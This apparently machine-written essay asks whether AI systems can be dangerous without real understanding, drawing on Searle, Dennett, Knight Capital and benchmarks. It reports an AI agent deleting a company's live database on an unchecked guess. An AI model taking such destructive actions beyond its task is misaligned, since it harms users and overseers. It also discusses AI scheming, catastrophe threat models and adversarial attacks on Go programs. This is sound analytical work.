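# Whether AI systems can be dangerous without genuine understanding

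## The dispute and its terms

Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot be very dangerous because they do not really understand anything. Others reply that a system only has to be good at something to do harm with it, whatever explains its success. Both sides can find support in a case from April 2026, when an AI program fixing a minor fault in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the program's later account, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

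This could show a lack of understanding, a danger, or both. The program's statement that "I didn't understand what I was doing" is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it appears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AI systems can produce text that seems knowledgeable or intentional when the mechanism behind it does not support the interpretation people would give the same words from a person. The deletion itself is better evidence, but an engineer who had not read the hosting company's documentation might have made the same guess, and nobody would infer that the engineer understands nothing.

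As for danger, Crane's customers opened on a Saturday morning with no record of who was coming to collect a car. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the program's surroundings than on the program, because the hosting company, Railway, accepted the deletion without confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the data. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender similarly see poor security in recent hacking incidents, and they argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies onto their products.

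### Language models, agents and benchmarks

The program at PocketOS was an agent, which is a system built around a language model. A language model takes in text and computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A simple routine picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions involving the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

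Training sets those numbers. Engineers start with random weights and run the model over enormous amounts of existing text. At every position the model gives some probability *p* to the actual next token, and the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of that token and large if it gave the token almost no chance. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The expense is worthwhile because models with more weights and more training text get reliably better at the prediction, a trend that *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

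During training, engineers reward correct prediction and success, but they do not specify how the model should achieve them. The model might develop some kind of understanding because it helps, or it might manage with something simpler. Nobody can tell which from the training procedure alone.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second program, which *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of software tools. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs it on a real computer, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the output contains a signal that the task is finished. Agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, usually with no person watching. An agent's mistaken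 command takes effect at once, without anyone having to believe it first, unlike a chatbot's false statement.

Researchers measure how good such systems are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that different systems face the same test. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports a test in which 23 models wrote plans for robots and an automatic checker sorted each plan as unworkable, workable but unsafe, or workable and safe. The model that planned best failed to give a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it gave a dangerous plan on 28.3%. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated how long each task takes a human expert, then fitted a curve relating those times to each agent's chance of success. Scores like these measure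 competence, meaning reliable success at a task, whatever produces it. They do not measure understanding directly, though a high score may turn out to be evidence of it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of late 2026, public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research and development, and that their abilities there are getting harder to measure. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Agents do less well where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's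 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Three grades of harm

People who argue about whether AI is dangerous often have different harms in mind, and a system may need different things to cause each one. It helps to distinguish three grades of harm: local damage, large harm that people do with AI's help, and catastrophe that a system causes by its own actions.

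Local damage affects only the people and organisations near the system. The PocketOS deletion is an example, and a clearer one because Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Local damage can still be severe for the person affected, as when a language model encourages self-harm, which is one of the risks *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* lists.

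When people use AI to do large harm, they choose the aim and the system provides skill or labour. A fraud ring might have a model write its messages, or an attacker might have an agent look for weak points in a hospital's network. Harm of this kind could in principle be as large as any other, but it differs in that a person wants it to happen and directs the system.

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or of humanity that nobody can readily reverse. A system brings one about by its own actions if no person intended the outcome or directed the steps that led to it. The system need not be malicious. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes how a plan could run out of control without ill intent or a hidden agenda, because a system focused solely on its task might pursue it regardless of the consequences. The paper's example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an imagined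 AI that uses all available resources to make paperclips.

There is reason to separate harm that a person directs from harm that a system arrives at by itself, even where the damage would be equal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses AI "scheming", roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge do not share. On this account, a model that is merely capable of scheming creates a risk, but one "of a different order" from that of a model inclined to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

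One can consistently worry about one grade of danger and be calm about another. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, for example, held in June 2025 that the best language models of the day raised no immediate concern about catastrophe but had significant potential to cause harm.

### The two arguments

Defenders of the first argument, A, reason from competence.

- A1. To do harm, a system needs only competence.
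- A2. AI systems have competence without understanding.
- A3. So AI systems can be dangerous without understanding.

A1 rests on the idea that harm depends on what a system does. *Pandora's Toolbox* builds this into its definition of danger, which counts a program as dangerous if it is semantically equivalent to some dangerous program, meaning that the two behave in the same way. The definition deliberately leaves open what made the original program dangerous, since that is partly subjective, but it does not depend on whether the program understands what it does.

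A2 claims both that AI systems are competent and that they lack understanding. Benchmarks can support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, but this matters little to defenders of A, who include it mostly as a concession to the sceptic. If AI systems turned out to understand a great deal, A1 would still hold and competent systems could still do harm. The robot benchmark may support a stronger version of the argument, in which missing understanding is itself a source of danger. The best planner almost always found a way to do the task, but more than a quarter of the time that way was unsafe. If what the planner lacked counts as understanding, then lacking it made the planner more dangerous.

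The rival argument, B, is about catastrophe.

- B1. To bring about a catastrophe by its own actions, a system must carry out coherent long plans.
- B2. Such plans need understanding.
- B3. AI systems lack understanding.
- B4. So AI systems cannot bring about a catastrophe by their own actions.

The argument is valid. If catastrophe requires the plans and the plans require understanding, then a system without understanding cannot cause catastrophe. Anyone who rejects this conclusion (B4) must reject at least one of the premises.

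In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the computer scientist Walid Saba argues step by step that language models cannot be dangerous. He wrote it for the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, when GPT-4 was attracting wide attention. Hurricanes can do damage, as can knives in the wrong hands, but Saba counts an entity as dangerous only if it can decide on a goal. Suppose a system has the goal of causing harm. It must devise a plan made up of subgoals, and before moving from one to the next, it must know that it has achieved the first. That requires knowing what is true now that was not true before. Saba maintains that language models cannot decide what is true. He concludes that they cannot follow such a plan, and so cannot cause harm in this sense.

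The argument depends mostly on the step about truth. Saba has in mind a passive statistical model, whereas an agent receives output from the computer after each command, such as an error message or a list of files, and its next action depends on that output. Defenders of B can answer that an error message is only more text, which the model can judge no better than any other text. Their opponents can reply that the plan required only checking a result before going on, whatever that checking is called.

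B2 can also rest on less than knowledge and belief in Saba's sense. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes deliberate, goal-driven behaviour as relying on a model of the environment, which lets an agent avoid undesired outcomes without first trying actions in the world. On this account, a planner needs predictions good enough to act on, but it may not need the ability to reflect on its beliefs, which Saba emphasizes.

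A and B could both be sound, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that today's agents can write persuasive messages, break into computers and delete databases without understanding. Suppose also that a catastrophe would require a plan lasting many months, and that agents lack the understanding needed to sustain one. Then A is a sound argument about local damage and what people can do with AI's help, and B is a sound argument about catastrophe.

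A and B conflict only if defenders of A extend their conclusion to catastrophe. Even then, a defender of B can accept A1, including for catastrophe. By B1, a catastrophe requires competence at coherent long plans, and by B2, that competence requires understanding. So where catastrophe is concerned, the disputed premise of A is A2.

A and B can also both be right because "understanding" has more than one sense. It may mean conscious understanding, which requires a mind for which words and symbols mean something. It may also mean a world model, which is information inside a system that lets it predict what will happen next, given the present state and an action. Someone could consistently believe that a catastrophe requires a better world model than any AI system now has, but does not require conscious understanding. That person agrees with defenders of A that the absence of a conscious mind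 does not prevent a catastrophe, and accepts every premise of B if "world model" replaces "understanding".

The same ambiguity can make B invalid, because B works only if "understanding" means the same thing in B2 and B3. Many people will accept B3 if it is about conscious understanding, but B2 then needs a reason to think that planning requires a conscious mind. If "understanding" means having a world model, B2 is much easier to accept and B3 becomes an empirical question. A sceptic who takes the easier reading of each premise no longer has a valid argument, because the two premises are about different kinds of understanding. Defenders of A can make a similar mistake, since some harm that doesn't require a conscious mind may still require a world model.

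## Four meanings of understanding

The best-known argument that computers lack conscious understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he challenged some researchers' claim that a Yale program literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one kind of story, a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger arrived burnt. The program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never says so, because its programmers had supplied general information about restaurants.

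Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room while people outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing. The second and third come with rules in English for matching their symbols to those in earlier batches by shape alone. The third batch's rules also tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the batches a script (general information about restaurants), a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he has no idea what the Chinese means.

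When Searle works with the Chinese, he does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of it. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program is not enough for understanding. The same argument applies to any other program, since a person could follow its rules by hand. Searle concludes that a program is never sufficient for understanding by itself. He still thinks a machine can understand, because he takes brains to be machines that do.

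The systems reply holds that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers by letting the man memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The man now contains the whole system, and he still understands no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one only has rules about which squiggle follows which. He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the original question was whether right answers are enough.

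Searle's own answer has a similar weakness. It relies on the man finding no understanding of Chinese in himself, but someone who thinks a memorised program could amount to a second mind would not expect him to be aware of that mind's understanding.

The Chinese Room has the same implication for danger whether or not Searle is right. He designed the example so that the answers are the same with and without understanding. If he is right, a system can lack conscious understanding and still do exactly what a system with it would do. If the systems reply is right, the room does understand, and the sceptic loses this reason for thinking that computers do not. Either way, nobody can use the example to show that AI systems lack understanding and then infer that they will be less capable as a result. Searle later used similar reasoning to dismiss fears of superintelligent machines, but in 1980 he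 did not object to using computers as powerful tools. Conscious understanding may well help to cause what people do, and the example suggests only that something else could produce the same behaviour.

### Explaining, predicting and coping

Someone who says that a mechanic understands engines is usually talking about explanatory grasp, not consciousness. Explanatory grasp means seeing how the facts of a domain depend on one another, so that one can say why something happens and what would follow if things were different. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare the mechanic with a novice driver who knows only to pull over when the temperature gauge reaches red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid circulates to keep the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow. So the mechanic can explain why the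 temperature rose and predict which repair would bring it down.

Having a world model requires less, because a system can predict what an action will lead to without being able to explain why. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets to within a small fraction of a degree, but he could not explain why they followed his laws. Isaac Newton could, because he derived the same motions from gravity. Kepler was predicting motions he could not affect, but for an agent, the effect of its own actions is often the most important thing to predict. The agent at PocketOS predicted that effect incorrectly.

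Robust competence is success that persists when conditions become unfamiliar or hostile. Unlike explanatory grasp or a world model, it is defined entirely by results, and it can have several causes. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of the warrior Achilles, who wins all sorts of battles mainly through strength, speed and trained reflexes. Kepler's success at prediction, by contrast, depends almost entirely on his grasp of how planets move.

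These abilities, such as explaining well and acting well, do not always occur together. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings and explain their choices. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it named matched the measured changes. In one set of tasks, the models tried to improve how a compiler turns a program into machine instructions. Much of what determines the result there is hidden, and successful choices outnumbered correct explanations by 31 percentage points. In the other set, the models adjusted the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains. The causes are easier to observe there, and correct explanations outnumbered successful choices by 30 points.

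The evidence comes from only two domains, and the 95% confidence interval for the total swing is wide, from 33 to 91 points. An incorrect explanation might not show what a model lacks, because the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the choice. But the results give a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence of skill, or skill as evidence that the explanation is right.

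### Understanding as a sign of competence

If a system can understand in one sense but not another, why do people use one word for all of them? Queloz and Beckmann propose that people have the concept of understanding because it helps them find robust competence. A passenger wants a pilot who can cope with an emergency, but at best knows that the pilot has completed some routine flights. A track record takes work to assemble, covers only some conditions, and may look the same for a pilot who could handle something new and one who could not.

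A quicker test is to ask people to explain a principle, say what would happen if something were different, or handle an unusually hard case. Good answers are evidence that they will also succeed in untested situations. On this hypothesis, people use the concept of understanding as a proxy, looking for a certain state of mind because it predicts performance they cannot observe directly. The same state helps them decide whom to learn from.

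Queloz and Beckmann identify that state as a mental model of a domain's structure, meaning an internal representation whose parts relate to one another roughly as the parts of the domain do. Its owner may be unable to put it into words. For example, a chess grandmaster can have a sense of position that shows only in their moves.

Some philosophers go further and treat understanding as nothing more than competence. Robert Brandom takes understanding mathematics to be mastery of its moves. Queloz and Beckmann resist this because competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. Two students with identical marks can differ in whether they will solve next year's problems, and how their minds are organised explains why. Equating understanding with competence would lose that explanation. It would also make understanding useless as a proxy for competence,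 since people would have to establish the competence before they could say that someone understood.

This is a good reason to keep the ideas apart, but the proxy may work less well for machines. Queloz and Beckmann say the usual signs of understanding are reliable because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without the right mental model. A system trained on a huge amount of human writing, including many explanations, might produce some of the signs in another way.

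### Opaque understanding

Their account also explains how a system could understand something that nobody can come to understand from it. Suppose someone has to report whether it is raining for every hour of the day. Without a pattern, this takes 24 symbols. If a cold front always brings six hours of rain, the person can report just the hour the rain starts and any exceptions. A model that predicts the data allows a shorter description of it.

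To put this formally, let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits needed to record some data *D* directly, *L*(*M*) the number needed to describe a model *M*, and *L*(*D*|*M*) the number needed to record the data for someone who already has the model. The model compresses the data if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*).

An outcome to which the model gave probability *p* adds −log *p* to *L*(*D*|*M*), which is also the penalty used to train language models. Training therefore directly reduces *L*(*D*|*M*) but puts much less pressure on *L*(*M*), and the model may end up with billions of weights. People are under pressure to keep both small. They have limited memories, and they need to demonstrate their understanding and teach what they know, which favours something short like Kepler's three laws.

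Queloz and Beckmann use "opaque understanding" for strong prediction combined with a model too complex to communicate, and they include many deep learning systems and large climate models. If they are right, people's inability to follow a system's workings is no evidence that it lacks a model of its subject. It does make the system harder to trust, because people lose some of the quick tests they would use on a pilot and have to rely on the system's record.

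Compression alone does not show what a model represents. A stenographer could shorten an astronomer's records by abbreviating recurring words without learning anything about the planets. A program that makes .zip files exploits repetition similarly. A language model that predicts text well might have captured patterns in how people write about engines, how engines work, or some mixture of the two.

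### Evidence from failures and from inside models

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, treat brittleness (unpredictable errors and poor performance in new conditions) as a key sign that AI systems lack understanding. They describe a test in which the language model BERT read a short argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of a citizen for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the correct answer. When they altered the test so that these clues no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly that of random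 guessing.

This is good evidence that BERT lacked a model of what the arguments were about, because its score collapsed when the researchers made a change that would not have affected a system with such a model. It isn't evidence about conscious understanding, since Searle's room would pass the same test and, on his view, understands nothing. Passing is also weaker evidence for such a model than failing is against it. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that a much larger system might pass every test of this kind by exploiting very subtle correlations. They leave open whether that would be competence without comprehension or a new, nonhuman form of understanding, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that their survey offers no definition that would settle this.

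Someone who understands a subject still makes mistakes, but Queloz and Beckmann expect those mistakes to follow a pattern that reflects the limits of that person's model of the subject. Erratic mistakes are a stronger sign that there is no model.

Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review this work and argue against the view that language models only match surface patterns. At the extreme, that view would make a language model resemble Blockhead, philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic table.

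Their central example is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that becomes strong when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to descriptions in different languages and to pictures, and it reaches full strength only for that bridge. The pattern could still be a by-product, so the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but this time it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore helps produce the model's answers.

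Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding, since one representation unites many descriptions of the same thing. They distinguish it from a grasp of particular facts and how they change, and from principled understanding, in which the model replaces memorised cases with a general rule. Evidence for principled understanding comes from "grokking", in which a model that has long done little except memorise its training examples abruptly starts to succeed on examples it has never seen. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if a compact rule had replaced a long list of cases.

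These findings are strong evidence that language models are not just lookup tables, but they do not establish that a given answer came from one of the more sophisticated mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz find that such mechanisms coexist with memorised fragments and crude shortcuts in the same model, so a system may have a good model of one topic and rely on word associations for another. An agent also needs a world model that predicts what its actions will do, which a representation of a bridge does not provide by itself.

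### A student, a calculator and a proof

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) rejects the idea that language models must either think like humans or understand nothing at all. Cases unrelated to language models show how much room there is between these two extremes.

A student who has memorised the answers to a physics exam scores full marks but would fail if the questions changed slightly, so the student's competence is not robust. The student also lacks explanatory grasp and a useful model of how the objects in the questions would behave. Yet the student is conscious and knows what the words "ball" and "slope" mean. This conscious understanding of the sentences does not prevent the student from failing when the questions change.

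A calculator is almost the reverse. Searle says his adding machine has zero understanding, and few people would disagree. It cannot explain why a sum comes out as it does, but it handles sums that nobody has entered before as easily as familiar ones. Within arithmetic, it is more robust than most people. Engineers who understood addition built the rule into the machine, so it needs no understanding of its own. It also doesn't need to predict anything about its surroundings, because 17 times 23 is the same everywhere.

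The hardest of the three cases is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture places all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no paper with the proof, which consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

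The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. A checker compares symbols with rules, much as Searle does in his room, so its result would be the same whether or not Claude knows what a prime number is.

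Explanatory grasp seemed to be missing. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, proving a new theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. They have a point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but their complaint is about what people can learn from this one, and the hypothesis is still proved.

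It is less clear which kind of understanding Claude had. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), *Quanta Magazine* reported months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance, and quoted a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody finds such an argument by combining symbols at random, so some model of the structure of number theory must have guided the search. Alpöge supplied part of that model, but he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so Claude seems to have had opaque understanding. The proof is weaker evidence of robust competence, because Lean rejects every invalid step and Claude could make any number of mistakes and try again, which an agent deleting files cannot do.

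Some of the difficulty in understanding the proof also came from the way it was written. Alpöge has said that most of it is probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within five days, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The team's readable edition is about four times longer, so the shortest version is not the easiest to follow. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with the help of several AI models, was 265 pages long in late November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

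### What would change without each kind

If Searle is right that a system can lack conscious understanding, that lack need not change anything the system does. Explanatory grasp is an intermediate case. Kepler's and Newton's theories give much the same forecasts for Venus, but only Newton's also covers comets and the motion of objects on Earth. A system without explanatory grasp may therefore do just as well as one with it on familiar problems, but worse when it has to apply what it has learned to a new domain.

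If a system lacks a world model, this must show in its behaviour wherever the right action depends on consequences that vary. Suppose the same command is harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. A system with no information about this difference will treat the folders alike, or get them right by luck. Reflexes and fixed rules can replace prediction only where the same response keeps working.

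Blockhead, a table that lists the right action for every situation without predicting anything, is a weak counterexample because no physical system could store it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of just 100 tokens, and the table would need a reply to each. Even an imaginary complete table might still contain a world model. If it listed the right action for every goal, someone could work out from it which actions lead to which results. A theorem about long tasks makes a version of this argument exact.

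If understanding means robust competence, it affects behaviour by definition, because a system without it fails when conditions change. This weakness may go unnoticed while conditions are routine. Failure can make a system less or more dangerous, depending on whether the system had to succeed to cause harm.

| Sense | Test | Possible bearing on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious understanding | No test of behaviour is decisive, because Searle's room would pass | Its absence need not prevent any harm |
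| Explanatory grasp | Ask why something happened and what would follow if things were different, then check the answers | May help a system carry harmful skills into new domains |
| World model | Compare predicted with actual effects of actions, including in new situations | May be necessary for planned harm; errors in it can cause accidents |
| Robust competence | Change the conditions, or let an opponent change them | May be necessary for harm against resistance; its absence can cause accidents |

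## Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skill that does not depend on understanding. His essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* traces the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Before Darwin, most people assumed that anything as well designed as an eye must come from a mind that knew how to design it. In 1868 one of Darwin's critics, Robert Beverly MacKenzie, complained that the new theory allowed someone to make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how. MacKenzie thought this was absurd, but Dennett accepts it as a fair summary. Natural selection keeps the variants that happen to reproduce best, and over a very long time this produces eyes and wings without anything in the process understanding what they are for.

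Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who calculated tables for navigation and gunnery, work that required some mathematics. Turing split each step of such a person's work into simpler ones, until no step required any judgment. For example, it is hard to tell 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance, but a machine can cross off one digit from each in turn and check which number runs out first. He then described a single machine, made from a small stock of steps like these, that could carry out any computation correctly without understanding arithmetic.

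Computers do arithmetic without understanding it, but one might object that this only moves the comprehension elsewhere, since Turing and later programmers understood arithmetic. Dennett answers that evolution had no programmer, and that Turing went on to describe machines that learn. Training a language model resembles evolution in that it rewards success without specifying how to achieve it.

The cuckoo chick shows what Dennett means by comprehension. His *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* describes how the chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. This behaviour has a good reason, but the chick does not need to know it, and neither the chick nor natural selection represents it anywhere. The chick does not understand why it behaves as it does. The example works whether or not the chick is conscious.

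Dennett thinks comprehension is real and that machines could have it. He says that a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, because it reliably adds when it receives the command, and that a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. In his view, engineers can combine such parts into more competent systems until the result deserves to be called comprehending. He sees no sharp line between partial and full comprehension, even in people. A small child only partly understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says the same of himself and E = mc². In a talk for Big Think, he described comprehension as an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them.

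If understanding comes in degrees, both arguments about danger face a problem. Defenders of A say that AI systems have competence without understanding (A2), but Dennett thinks that denying a system all comprehension becomes less persuasive as its competence grows. Defenders of B, who say that AI systems lack understanding (B3), need to say how much the systems lack and how much a long plan requires. Searle would reject the idea that understanding comes in degrees, but he and Dennett agree that a machine can calculate correctly without understanding, and the argument for danger requires only that.

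### What Dennett feared

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), quoted at length in Maden's *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (2024), Dennett allowed that superhuman machine intelligence was possible in principle but thought it far harder to build than enthusiasts claimed. He did not expect machines to take over, but he worried that people would overestimate what their machines comprehend and give them too much authority. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that the real danger was giving authority to machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards".

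Dennett thought people could come to rely too heavily on AI systems through a series of sensible decisions. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit, and patients would be right to prefer the program. Dennett saw nothing wrong with such delegation as long as people kept the machine's limits in mind and kept up their own skills. He doubted they would do either, because people had been crediting programs with understanding since ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and skills fade without practice.

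In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), Dennett therefore proposed licensing the operators of AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane drivers. To get a licence, an operator would have to find the gaps in a system's abilities. By 2023 he was also worried about programs that pass for people online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling these "counterfeit people" the most dangerous artifacts in human history. In a passage that Crooked Timber (2023) reproduces, he compared them with counterfeit money because forgers undermine the trust a society depends on.

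Dennett agrees with the sceptic that the machines do not comprehend, but treats this as a reason for alarm. His fear fits the PocketOS deletion, where an agent with authority over live data acted on a guess. His 2019 description of the machines as "helpless" and not agents at all fits today's agents less well. His main example was IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which could only give answers, whereas today's agents also act on their answers.

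### From competence to harm

Dennett's cases suggest an argument that supports A in more detail.

- C1. Competence can arise without comprehension.
- C2. Some competence of this kind is enough to cause serious harm.
- C3. Training can give AI systems competence of this kind.
- C4. So AI systems can cause serious harm without comprehension.

Evolution and Turing's machine establish C1, but to judge how much harm is possible, we need more harmful cases than the cuckoo or a machine doing sums.

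The smallpox virus did great harm without comprehending anything. By common estimates, it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, though it had no brain, senses or plan. Natural selection had made it very good at entering human cells and making them copy it.

Smallpox is also a problem for B. According to B1, a system can cause a catastrophe by its own actions only if it carries out long, coherent plans, but smallpox caused one without any plans. Defenders of B can limit B1 to AI systems and treat the virus as a special case, because it multiplies inside its victims and its descendants adapt. That reply is reasonable, but B1 then needs an argument that no AI system could spread or adapt in a comparable way, and computer worms already copy themselves from machine to machine.

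The digger wasp is a favourite example of behaviour that looks intelligent and isn't. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it inside for her young to eat. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was in the burrow. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this about forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. (Writers who repeat the story often leave out that wasps from another colony did so after a few rounds.)

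Fabre's experiment makes the wasp look foolish, but it does not help the cricket. The wasp's routine almost always works, because there is rarely an experimenter at the burrow to disrupt it. A weakness found by experiment protects a victim only if someone exploits it in time.

Software with no comprehension harmed the trading firm Knight Capital when it malfunctioned. On 1 August 2012, the firm's system for sending orders to US stock exchanges lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets, traced the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

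The system took each customer's order and sent out smaller orders until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. A function called Power Peg had once done this, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, orders that reached this server set off Power Peg, which kept sending out orders because the counter no longer stopped it. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

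People had chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

Knight's software was very competent at placing orders but failed to stop when it had placed enough, and the loss required both. A slower system would have made the same error, but someone could have switched it off after a few hundred trades. The case also differs from what Dennett feared, since nobody at Knight imagined that the software understood the stock market. Correcting people's beliefs about machine minds would therefore have made no difference, though by the SEC's account a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

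C2 therefore seems well supported, but the examples support it in different ways. The virus and the wasp do harm by doing what evolution shaped them to do, while Knight's software did harm because it malfunctioned at high speed.

### Go programs and their blind spot

The main objection to the argument is that competence without comprehension is brittle. Evolution and training can test a system only in conditions that come up. A system that merely repeats what worked before may fail when conditions change, whereas one that comprehends its situation can work out a new response. If so, people could defeat a hostile system by putting it in a situation unlike any in its training.

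The best evidence for this comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

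Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. They used nearly the same training method as KataGo's developers, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching for a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could give the network any position and see the output, but it had no access to the weights.

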